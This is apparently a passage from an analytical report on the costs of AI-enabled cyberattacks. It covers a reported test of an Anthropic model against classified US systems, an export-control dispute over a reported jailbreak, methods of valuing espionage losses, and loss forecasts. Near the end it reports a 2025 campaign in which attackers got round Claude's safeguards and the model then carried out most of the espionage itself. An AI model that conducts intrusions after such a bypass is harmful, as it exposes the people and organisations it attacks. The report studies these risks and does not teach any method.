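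| Which systems | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Highly sensitive and secure government systems, number not given |
| How long it took | Hours | Hours |
| Circumstances | Not stated in the quoted remark | A test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, through Project Glasswing |

The official added that finding the vulnerabilities within hours did not mean that Mythos could exploit them in that time. This leaves open whether it exploited any later. Both accounts could be roughly accurate if Mythos found flaws within hours and the testers then used some of them to gain access. Rudd or Warner may also have used "broke into" loosely, to mean finding a way in.

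The official's account is a better guide to what Mythos did than Warner's remark, because only the official distinguished between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the exercise as a red-team test, in which intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified systems to look for weaknesses. Neither account suggests that an outsider attacked the systems.

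### What such a test can show

If the testers used real classified systems, the result is valuable evidence that cyber ranges cannot provide. AISI builds its ranges for testing, whereas a working government network has accumulated software, settings and mistakes over many years. Finding serious flaws in such a network within hours would show that the models' abilities extend to specialised government systems.

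Before anyone could use a list of flaws to break in, they would have to check which flaws are real, which ones an attacker could reach, and which would lead to anything secret. Mythos Preview can write exploits, so Warner's account is possible, but the model could exploit only a minority of the flaws in ExploitGym. Even if the number of flaws found in the NSA's test were public, it would not show how many systems the model could have taken over.

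Where the model started also matters. Separation from the internet protects a classified network against distant attackers, but an agency testing its own network can run the model inside it. The Next Web reports that the NSA has authorisation to keep using Mythos on classified networks. A foreign attacker would first have to get in, then either get an AI model working inside the network or find a way to communicate with one outside.

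A test that starts inside the network shows how far a disloyal employee, or a spy who already had access, might get with the model's help. Governments have good reason to worry about both, but the test doesn't show that someone with an internet connection and a copy of the model could read classified files.

It is also unclear how much human help Mythos had in the test. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for particular operations, possibly including break-ins to networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is not public whether any of them took part in the test. If NSA specialists and Anthropic engineers directed the model, the test measured what a leading state (TA5) can do with AI on a network it knows well, and a criminal group with the same model would achieve much less.

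Warner's contrast between hours and weeks implies that testers could already break in if they had weeks to do it. If so, Mythos mainly provided throughput uplift, by making skilled people faster. That would still be serious, because defenders would have less time to notice an intrusion. Measuring the uplift would require knowing how long equally skilled testers took on the same systems without the model, and nobody has published that comparison.

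Working quickly could also make the model easier to detect, since Irregular found that even the later GPT-6 Astra was weak at evading detection. Neither Warner nor the official said whether anyone was defending the systems during the test, or whether the defenders noticed the model's activity.

### What remains undisclosed

The date of the test is uncertain. It almost certainly took place before 11 June, the date Tom's Hardware gives, because at the hearing, which began at 10 o'clock that morning, Warner was already describing what Rudd had told him. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), a blog post that traces the sources of the story, notes that Axios had reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview to scan its own systems for exploitable flaws. The test could therefore have happened at any time in the two months before the hearing.

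That makes Mythos Preview the more likely model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke, although the NSA could have had it sooner.

"Our classified systems" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the NSA's own systems, the military's, or the whole government's. The agencies have not revealed how many systems they tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether "almost all" refers to five systems or five hundred. The agencies also have not revealed whether the systems were in everyday use, how serious the flaws were, or whether anyone has repaired them. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker.

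Warner did not mention the claim again in a July speech that called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). That is weak evidence that he has backed away from it, as he may have wanted to avoid discussing a classified test again.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, the day after the hearing, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. These rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports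 that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. According to Straight Arrow, the order was the first time the United States had applied such controls directly to an AI model, and it cut off AISI.

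Anthropic said the letter cited national security but did not specify the concern. According to the company, officials had told it verbally about a possible "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way to get round the model's safeguards. In Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and identify its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

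Anthropic has an interest in making the problem sound small, but it had some outside support. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Talks the following week ended without agreement. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that the Commerce Department was willing to restore Fable 5 for consumers if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns, but the two sides disagreed about whether the concerns were valid.

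On 26 June, the government allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when a controlled product reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and address them.

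The government's reasons remained unclear even to some members of Congress. In August, Warner and four other senators wrote to the administration to complain about the secrecy of the process. Their letter, included in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), refers to an undisclosed concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" but does not mention the test on classified systems.

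### Whether the test caused the order

No public source shows that the NSA's test led to the order. Several outlets inferred a connection because the two stories came out close together. Tom's Hardware wrote that Rudd's remark "now appears to supply the missing context", and Virtual Uncle argued that the government's real concern was the model's hacking ability, which repairing the safeguards could not remove.

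The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The order came one day after the public heard about the test through Warner's remark, but officials must have known about it before he spoke.

A better argument for a connection is that the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted users could have, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. A concern about Mythos' underlying ability would explain this, and so would a fear that the wrong people might gain access. The CyberSec Guru describes press reports that US officials had become alarmed that SK Telecom, a South Korean company in Project Glasswing, had access, because they suspected the company of ties to China. Lutnick's reference to diversion fits the second explanation fairly well, though it is also normal language for export controls.

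The way the dispute ended makes it less likely that the test was the main cause of the order. The negotiations were about the jailbreak, and the government withdrew the order after eighteen days. The security measures that Anthropic accepted would not have reduced Mythos's ability to break into classified systems. The Next Web, which covered the test in detail, treats the order as the result of a separate dispute. The test could still have made officials more anxious about the models in general, but that is speculation.

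### The December findings in cryptography

Governments also encrypt classified information, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. This lets them send secrets over lines that an enemy might tap. A serious weakness in an encryption method could therefore expose information without anyone breaking into the network.

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* relayed the story.

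The two companies responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

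Weaknesses in cryptography range from a slight theoretical advantage for an attacker to a practical way of reading messages, so the announcement is not evidence that anyone can now read classified traffic.

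## How the damage of a classified breach might be valued

If a foreign state used an AI model to copy files from a ministry's classified network, the loss would be hard to express in money. The ministry would still have the files, and its work might go on as before. Any harm would come later, for example if a rival used the files to build a better radar or arrest an informant.

Secrets also have no market price. The nearest thing to one may be what an intelligence service pays a spy. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, gave the CIA Soviet military secrets from 1978 to 1985. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) recounts the case from the CIA's own files. The agency agreed in 1980 to pay him a salary equivalent to the US president's, and by the end of 1983 it was holding over $1 million for him. The US Air Force estimated that his material had saved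 about $2 billion in research and development, roughly 2,000 times the amount held for him. The salary reflected what Tolkachev would accept, and he wanted it mainly as proof that the CIA valued his work.

The people who know most about the losses from a classified breach often have reasons to hide them, and some victims do not know they have lost anything. The Soviet Union, for example, took about seven years to catch Tolkachev. Halstead and Righetti excluded harm to national security from their damage totals for worms.

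### Harm graded in words

The US government uses words rather than numbers to estimate the harm from losing a secret. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official who classifies information must be able to "identify or describe the damage" that its disclosure could cause. The lowest of the three levels, Confidential, is for information whose disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, and the highest, Top Secret, is for "exceptionally grave damage".

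An official who has significant doubt about the right classification level must choose the lower one. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment.

Classification levels rank documents by the harm their disclosure could cause, but they do not establish whether a Top Secret document is worth ten Secret ones or a thousand. Each level is also a forecast, made before anyone knows who might obtain the information. A file could do great harm if one government obtained it and almost none if it went to another that already knew its contents.

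The number of stolen documents is an unreliable measure of the damage. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material has to carry its markings over to the new document, so one secret can appear in hundreds of classified files. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A thief who gathered those facts from several unclassified systems could then do damage that no single document's marking would indicate.

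The order recognises that most secrets lose their sensitivity. If an official cannot set an earlier declassification date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Information that would clearly reveal a human source, or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified longer. A valuation therefore has to account for how much the information mattered when it was stolen and how much longer it would have mattered.

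The CIA made similar judgements about Soviet secrets. In early 1978, its headquarters refused to let officers in Moscow contact Tolkachev, partly because his first sample of intelligence seemed unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union. Just over a year later, an American military official described his full documentation of new weapons as "of incalculable value". The assessment changed partly because Tolkachev had delivered far more material by then, and partly because the first sample had looked less important until the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted such information.

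### What a damage assessment has to establish

Officials classify information according to how much harm they expect its disclosure to cause. After a breach, investigators assess the harm from that particular loss, which they can do without putting a dollar figure on it. They must first find out what the other side obtained. They then judge what the recipient can do with it, which plans, systems or people it puts at risk, and what the government should change.

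A damage assessment starts with what was taken, and even that can be uncertain. Tolkachev had to sign for any documents he borrowed from outside his own field, and he needed written permission for those of other institutes. He warned the CIA that these records would quickly identify him if the KGB suspected a leak. They would also have helped the KGB reconstruct what he had taken. He hoped to keep the KGB from learning the full volume, and Royden points out that not knowing it would have greatly complicated a Soviet damage assessment.

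Access logs on a computer network record who opened which files, as sign-out cards do for paper documents. If an intruder has deleted the logs, or the network never kept them, investigators may know that someone got in but not which files were taken. They must then assume either that everything on the system is compromised, which may lead to expensive and unnecessary changes, or that only some of it is, which may leave people in danger.

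Governments have good reason to keep their damage assessments secret, because an assessment that explains why a stolen file matters would help the thief. Outsiders mostly have to rely on partial figures, which come from four ways of measuring the loss.

| Method | What it measures | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Response cost | What the victim spends on dealing with the breach | US Office of Personnel Management, 2015 |
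| Replacement cost | What it costs to replace the compromised system or source | MiG-25 fighter, 1976 |
| Recipient's gain | What the stolen knowledge is worth to those who obtain it | Tolkachev; East German industrial espionage |
| Later harm | What others do with stolen tools | Shadow Brokers leak, 2017 |

### The cost of responding

The breaches of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) are the best publicly documented of the four. OPM's systems were unclassified, but they held the background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances. One intrusion exposed the personnel records of about 4.2 million people, and another exposed the background-investigation records of 21.5 million. About 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the total was 22.1 million.

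Most of the published costs are for protecting these people against identity theft. The figures differ widely because they were compiled at different times and measure different things.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | $133 million | A contract for three years of services for 21.5 million people |
| January 2017 | About $240 million | Money that OPM had committed to these services so far |
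| November 2018 | About $421 million | The same, almost two years later |
| 2026, looking back | Up to $756 million | The combined value of two contracts with the main provider |

The 2015 figure is from OPM (2015). The next figure is from *Identity Theft Services* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Nextgov's *Identity Theft Services Inefficient at Addressing Data Breach Risks, Watchdog Says* (2019) quotes the GAO's later total. The contract values, $340 million and up to $416 million, are from Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026).

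The combined contract value is very close to the $760 million that a 2020 government review gave as the cost of the OPM hack. If the review based its figure on the contracts, it measured what the government could have spent on identity protection, which may be more than it actually spent.

Very little of the money went to people who had suffered a financial loss. By September 2018, about 3 million people had used the services, and 61 of them had received insurance payouts averaging $1,800, or about $110,000 in total. A legal settlement made another $63 million available to people who could show financial hardship. The government paid $4.8 million to just over 5,000 of them and returned the rest to the Treasury.

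Spending on the response to a breach partly reflects politics. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) first offered victims of its two breaches identity-protection coverage for 18 months or three years, depending on the breach. Congress then required ten years of coverage and $5 million of insurance per person. The Government Accountability Office considered this much insurance likely unnecessary, because claims rarely exceeded a few thousand dollars. It also found that OPM had bought duplicate services for the 3.6 million people affected by both breaches.

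*Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a bill that would make the victims' protection lifelong. If Congress passed it, the cost of responding to the breach would rise greatly, although the theft would be no more harmful than before. OPM has instead let the services expire, citing their high cost and the very low level of claims.

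The main harm may be espionage rather than identity theft. Most reporting attributes the hack to China, and a state has little need to open credit cards in American officials' names. GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) notes that foreign states can use personal information to support espionage. An intelligence service could keep the OPM records for years and combine them with data from other thefts to identify officials and their families. DiMolfetta points out that a junior employee's record becomes far more valuable if that person later takes a sensitive job.

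The cost of credit monitoring after the OPM breach does not measure the damage to the intelligence agencies. The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority concluded that this damage "will never be truly known", according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. Response costs are real and relatively easy to audit, but in this case they are almost no guide to how much China gained.

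### The cost of replacing what was compromised

If a rival learns how a weapon works, the owner can replace the parts that are no longer secret. In 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected by flying a MiG-25 fighter to Japan. The Soviet Union was reportedly expected to spend $3 billion re-equipping its MiG-25s as a result.

The $3 billion figure has a weak source. Royden takes it from a note by Tolkachev, who had heard it on the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, which attributed it to "American specialists". Tolkachev used it to ask for more money, arguing that if one defection had cost the Soviet Union that much, several million dollars was a reasonable price for details of the technology that would go into the re-equipped MiG-25. The example is useful for showing the reasoning behind the method, but the amount could be badly wrong.

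Even an accurate figure for replacement costs can overstate the loss. New equipment is usually better than what it replaces, so some of the money buys an improvement. If the Soviet air force would have installed new radars a few years later anyway, the defection mainly made it spend the money sooner.

The cost of replacing a compromised system can also understate the loss, because it leaves out any harm suffered before the replacement is ready. In July 1980, a CIA memorandum estimated that if the Soviet Union discovered Tolkachev's spying, it would need at least eight to ten years to design, test and deploy replacements for the technology he had compromised. Throughout that period, Soviet aircraft would have had to fly with equipment that the United States understood. This might have done no harm in peacetime, but in a war the Soviet Union could have lost aircraft and lives, and possibly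 the war, as a result.

Some of what a breach destroys cannot be replaced. Tolkachev's own identity was an American secret, and Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard, a CIA officer dismissed in 1983, betrayed it to the KGB. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986. The CIA might never have found another engineer with the same access who was willing to help, and an estimate of what it would spend on recruiting one would leave out Tolkachev's death.

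### What the recipient gains

A third method values a breach by its benefit to whoever obtains the secrets. The most famous such figure is the $2 billion for Tolkachev. According to The Washington Times (2015), it originated when Gus Hathaway, the CIA's former Moscow chief, asked the Air Force how much the material had saved in research and development. The answer was "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion".

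The date of the estimate is unclear. *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic, 2016), a review of David Hoffman's book about the case, places it in mid-1980 on one page and in 1982 on the next. Tolkachev kept supplying documents until 1985, so an estimate from 1980 would cover only about two years of his work. Both Hoffman and Dujmovic think the total benefit went far beyond $2 billion.

The CIA's files contain other judgements that are easy to confuse with savings. Military officials thought in 1979 that Tolkachev's material had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". The Air Force completely changed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package in one of its latest fighters. In September 1980, the Defense Department credited Tolkachev with helping to shape billions of dollars of research. Redirecting a billion-dollar programme is worth less than a billion dollars unless the original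 programme would have been a complete waste.

All of these judgements come from people who received the material or ran the spy, and who had some interest in the operation looking successful. The judgements also depend on the information being true. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was part of a Soviet deception, in which case his documents could have led the Americans to waste money. Dujmovic considers this speculative, and a 1979 military review found that Tolkachev's first reports fully matched what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications.

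Counting only research savings also leaves out any military advantage. Hoffman writes that American fighters shot down 39 Iraqi aircraft in 1991 without a loss, and that later fighting in the Balkans brought the total to 48, still without a loss. He treats Tolkachev's intelligence as only one of many causes, and nobody has worked out what share of those victories to credit to it.

### East German espionage and productivity

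The Tolkachev figure is one organisation's opinion about a single spy. Economists have measured the recipient's gain more systematically for East Germany, because a nearly complete database of its foreign intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that the Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, received from 1970 to 1989.

Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used keywords in the database to match the information to 16 industries. They then looked at how the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany changed in each industry over the following three years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The gap narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had received more information, relative to their size.

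The Stasi might have spied hardest on industries that were going to catch up or fall behind anyway, which would distort the comparison. To check this, the researchers used changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably had not planned. One test considered only informants already in place in 1970, and another used cases in which productive informants stopped reporting. The estimated effect was larger in both tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries, as one would expect if those countries never received it.

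The size of East Germany's gain is less certain. The 2017 version of the study estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6 per cent lower in 1989. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), puts the figure at 13.3 per cent. The 2017 version puts East German productivity at roughly 35 per cent of the West German level, which a 13.3 per cent fall would have reduced to about 30 per cent. The Stasi's main target was computers and electronics. By the 2017 estimate, West Germany was about five times as productive as East Germany in this industry and would have been six to seven times as productive without the spying.

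The effect on West Germany is more informative for valuing a breach. East Germany gained from the stolen knowledge, but the effect on the productivity of West German industry was close to zero and statistically insignificant. An estimate of West Germany's loss based on East Germany's gain would therefore have been far too high.

This result depends on the two countries' firms having mostly sold in separate markets. The researchers expect that a victim could lose more if its firms competed directly with those that received its secrets. American and Chinese firms often compete directly. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists other reasons for caution, including East Germany's planned economy, the Western trade embargo and changes in spying technology.

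Most of the stolen information seems to have been of little use. From 1980, the Stasi graded much of it for quality, and rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity. The great majority, graded "average" or "valuable", had no significant effect, although items graded as low value also seemed to help a little. These uneven effects are another reason not to value a breach by the number of files taken.

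Espionage also harmed East Germany, as industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents of their own. The Stasi estimated that its industrial spying had saved about 75 million East German marks in research spending. That seems tiny beside the $2 billion that the US Air Force attributed to a single Soviet engineer. Estimates of research savings depend heavily on what officials assume they would otherwise have spent, and exclude what the stolen knowledge then adds to production.

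The East German study concerns commercial technology. Much of the information on a classified network, such as war plans or the names of informants, would never affect a rival's industrial productivity. A similar study of a classified breach could therefore find no effect even if the harm was severe.

### Harm from leaked tools

A classified network can also hold tools for attacking other networks. When the Shadow Brokers published the National Security Agency's exploits in April 2017, the agency lost tools it had developed in secret, and anyone could then use them against machines without the latest security updates.

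A government could have replaced the tools fairly cheaply, since an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop. The two worms that later used the exploits did far more harm. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The NotPetya figure alone is over a thousand times the highest price they found for an elite exploit.

Most of this cost fell on others, including shipping and pharmaceutical companies, English hospitals and much of the Ukrainian economy. A damage assessment limited to the agency's own losses would miss nearly all of it.

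Attributing the full $11 billion to the leak would also be wrong. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, leading states can almost certainly develop elite exploits themselves, so Russia could probably have built a worm like NotPetya without the Shadow Brokers. North Korea, which released WannaCry, is less likely to have that ability, so the leak may have mattered more for WannaCry, which caused less damage than NotPetya. But an attacker who uses a leaked exploit does not have to reveal one of its own, so the leak may have made Russia more willing to attack.

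Luck also affected the totals. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. If both worms had been worst-case versions, valuing the same leak by the later harm would have given a figure about ten times as large.

An advantage of this method is that it counts ordinary economic losses, which researchers can study in company accounts. But it works only for attacks that people notice and can trace to the leak. If a spy used the same exploits to read a ministry's files without being caught, the estimate would omit the harm.

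### Why the figures cannot be added

The four kinds of cost can't simply be added together, because some of them are alternatives. Replacing a compromised radar, for example, ends the advantage that the rival gained from understanding the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this advantage would cost the victim $100 million a year for ten years if the radar were not replaced, and that a new radar costs $400 million and takes three years to install. If the victim starts replacing the radar immediately, the breach costs it $700 million, made up of $400 million for the new radar and $300 million for the three years before it is installed. Adding the price of the radar to the full ten years of losses would give $1.4 billion, twice the actual cost.

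| Invented case | Lost advantage | New radar | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim keeps the old radar | $1,000 million | – | $1,000 million |
| The victim replaces it after three years | $300 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| Someone adds the two full amounts | $1,000 million | $400 million | $1,400 million |

The victim can lose $1,000 million or $700 million, depending on how it responds. It cannot lose $1,400 million, because that total includes seven years of harm that the new radar prevented.

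The figures also measure gains and losses to different parties. American taxpayers paid for OPM's contracts. The $2 billion was a benefit to the US Air Force, and the Soviet Union's loss from the same documents could have been larger or smaller. NotPetya's losses fell mainly on companies and on Ukraine. An estimate has to specify whose losses it includes before it can sensibly add such figures together. A government concerned only with its own security might leave out most of NotPetya. An economist measuring the world's output might count East Germany's higher productivity as a gain, though West Germany's government would have been unlikely to agree.

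The marginal damage of a breach is also hard to value, because a secret may leak more than once. Howard betrayed Tolkachev, but Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985, also gave the KGB his name. Royden concludes that Tolkachev would not have lasted long even without Howard's betrayal. If only one of them had kept quiet, the outcome would probably have been much the same, so the marginal damage of each betrayal was small even though the total loss was very large.

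The same reasoning applies to AI. A model that helps a state copy files its human spies already have adds almost no damage, but if it reaches files the spies could never have obtained, all of the resulting harm counts as added damage.

### Copying secrets and disrupting networks

Most cyberattacks with well-documented costs stopped people from working. These attacks are hard to miss, and the losses largely end once the machines work again, which good backups can speed up. Copying a file interrupts no work, and backups don't help because the owner still has the original. Recovering the stolen copy doesn't reverse the theft either, because the thief may have made others.

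Network disruption and file theft also cause losses at different times. An organisation whose network fails loses most in the first days and less as it recovers. A stolen file may cause no loss for years, then a large one when the recipient finds a use for it. After the KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, American analysts kept using the documents he had stolen until about 1990.

One reason was the quantity of material. In 1980, the CIA estimated that clearing a backlog of his documents would take eight clerks and three translators seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The Stasi received more than 8,600 pieces of information a year, of which only a few were very valuable. Both services needed a great deal of skilled labour to find and understand the useful items.

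AI could therefore increase the harm from a breach even if it played no part in the break-in. A language model can translate and search a large archive, including one stolen years ago, much faster than a team of clerks. It could help an intelligence service find the few files that matter, or match names in the OPM records with data from other thefts. This is an inference from how earlier services used stolen material, and none of these cases measures how much difference a model would make.

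The reported test of Mythos on classified American systems provides no example of breach damage to value. According to public accounts, the agencies were testing their own networks, so no outsider obtained files or gained from the result. The direct costs would be the test and any repairs. The flaws could still have led to losses if a foreign state had found them earlier, but investigators would know this only if they also found traces of an intruder.

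None of the dollar figures from these cases is an estimate of the cost of an AI-enabled breach of classified networks, and scaling them up would not produce one. The closest figure in the estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime is Anterola and colleagues' $12 billion a year for "national-scale compromise". But they assumed that figure for a world without the model, and did not derive it from the value of any secrets. To value a real breach, a government would need to know which files the intruder copied and what the recipient already knew. It would also have to predict what the recipient would do with the files over the following decade or more.

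## The largest loss estimates and the record of misuse so far

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made one of the highest damage estimates for any single AI model. Greenblatt wrote that if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in February, or came out as one the next day, it would cause "~100s of billions in damages, with a substantial chance of ~$1 trillion".

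Greenblatt's forecast is about a release of Mythos Preview's weights, which Anthropic has not published. It assumes that anyone could run the model without safeguards and that defenders had no time to prepare. Project Glasswing did not exist in February and had barely begun in April. The forecast therefore does not apply to the restricted versions that Anthropic released, or to an open release after months of repairs.

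Greenblatt seems to have published little reasoning for the numbers. The statement does not specify how likely a "substantial chance" is, how long the damage would take, or which kinds of attack would cause it. It also leaves open whether defenders, who would have had the same free model, could have prevented some of the losses.

The NotPetya attack cost around $10 billion, so a loss of $200 billion would be 20 times as large and a loss of $1 trillion 100 times. GovAI puts the worst case for a worm like those of 2017 at around $100 billion, so a single worm would probably not cause either loss. Losses that large would require several major worms, a very large rise in ordinary cybercrime, or both.

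Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview with published weights would add $135.8 billion in losses a year, which is the closest thing to a calculation for the same situation. The two estimates are fairly close if Greenblatt meant the damage over several years, but far apart if Greenblatt meant the first few months. Even close agreement would only weakly support Greenblatt's estimate, because Anterola and colleagues assumed most of their inputs.

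### Lower forecasts

Others who considered much the same situation expected far less damage. In April, Interconnects argued that a Mythos-like open model would strengthen the best attackers but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager", because so few people could afford to run it. The same article conceded that hacking might be a reason not to publish models above some level of ability. Lambert's later view almost directly contradicts Greenblatt's: the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert published no damage calculation either.

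Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, predicts "some number of billions of dollars in damage" from criminals using open models. It argues that governments are bad at preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins, so the first serious wave of hacking would lead them to ban open-weight models long before the internet became unusable. The post considers it possible but very unlikely that defenders with AI will prevent even this much damage.

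A ban would limit the damage only if it worked quickly. Governments cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and criminals in other countries could ignore the ban. A worm can do most of its damage within days. The argument is more convincing for fraud and ransomware, where losses build up over months, so a government has time to respond.

### Stress tests and worst cases

The largest published loss estimates for cyberattacks come from the insurance industry and are not about AI. In a study with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, Lloyd's (2023) estimated that an attack on a major financial payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The researchers assumed that the attack had disrupted business around the world and estimated the lost economic output in 107 countries. The United States would lose the most, $1.1 trillion, followed by China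 with $470 billion.

This is a stress test, which estimates the consequences of an event without predicting that it will happen. The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities.

| Version of the attack | Loss over five years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | Not given in the announcement | 0.50% |
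| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion. About half of that comes from the mildest version, because it is by far the most likely. The extreme version contributes about a seventh, although its loss is more than seven times that of the mildest version.

The period the probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's describes 3.32 per cent as the chance of a major attack in the next five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. Such an event has a 3.3 per cent chance of happening in any one year, and about a 16 per cent chance over five. If the percentages are yearly, the $140 billion is the expected loss for one year. If they cover five years, it is the expected loss for all five, and has to be divided by five for comparison with an annual estimate.

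The researchers thought the attack unlikely. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the British government had also studied attacks on the financial system and found a catastrophic one unlikely.

The Lloyd's study shows that a trillion-dollar loss is conceivable if an attack stops a system the whole economy depends on. It gives little support to Greenblatt's forecast because it does not estimate how much easier an AI model would make such an attack.

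| Published figure | What kind of estimate it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps about $1 trillion | Informal forecast, if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in early 2026 | Not stated |
| Anterola and colleagues: $135.8 billion | Risk model of the losses added by the same model with open weights | One year |
| Astral Codex Ten: "some number of billions" | Informal forecast for criminal use of open models | Until governments react |
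| Halstead and Righetti: around $100 billion | Worst case for a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya | One attack |
| Lloyd’s: $3.5 trillion | Stress test of an attack on a payments system | Five years after the attack |
| Lloyd’s: $16 trillion | Worst case in the same stress test | Five years after the attack |

### Losses that victims have reported

Measured losses from AI-assisted crime are much smaller than any of these figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, first included a section on AI in its report for 2025. The FBI linked 22,364 complaints to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of the $20.87 billion total. The security company Rankiteo's blog post *FBI Flags Cybercrime Losses Hit $20.87 Billion As AI Fuels Online Fraud* nevertheless describes the whole total as AI-driven.

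Most of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, and that the FBI could confirm $632 million of this as AI-assisted. Businesses lost more than $30 million to email fraud involving AI-written messages or cloned voices.

The FBI thinks the AI-linked total could be too low, because victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI. Undercounting is probably worse for hacking than for fraud, because a victim may notice something odd about a cloned voice, while an exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

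These figures are also a poor measure of hacking ability, because the scams worked by deceiving people, which takes convincing text, images and voices rather than exploits. They cover a year that ended more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. There will be no comparable figure for 2026, when the strongest models became available, until after the year ends.

### Espionage with Claude in 2025

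The best-known early case of AI-assisted hacking was espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers from China had used Claude against major technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, the attackers got round Claude's safeguards, and several copies of the model then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign with little human help. They looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, extracted data and turned it into intelligence reports.

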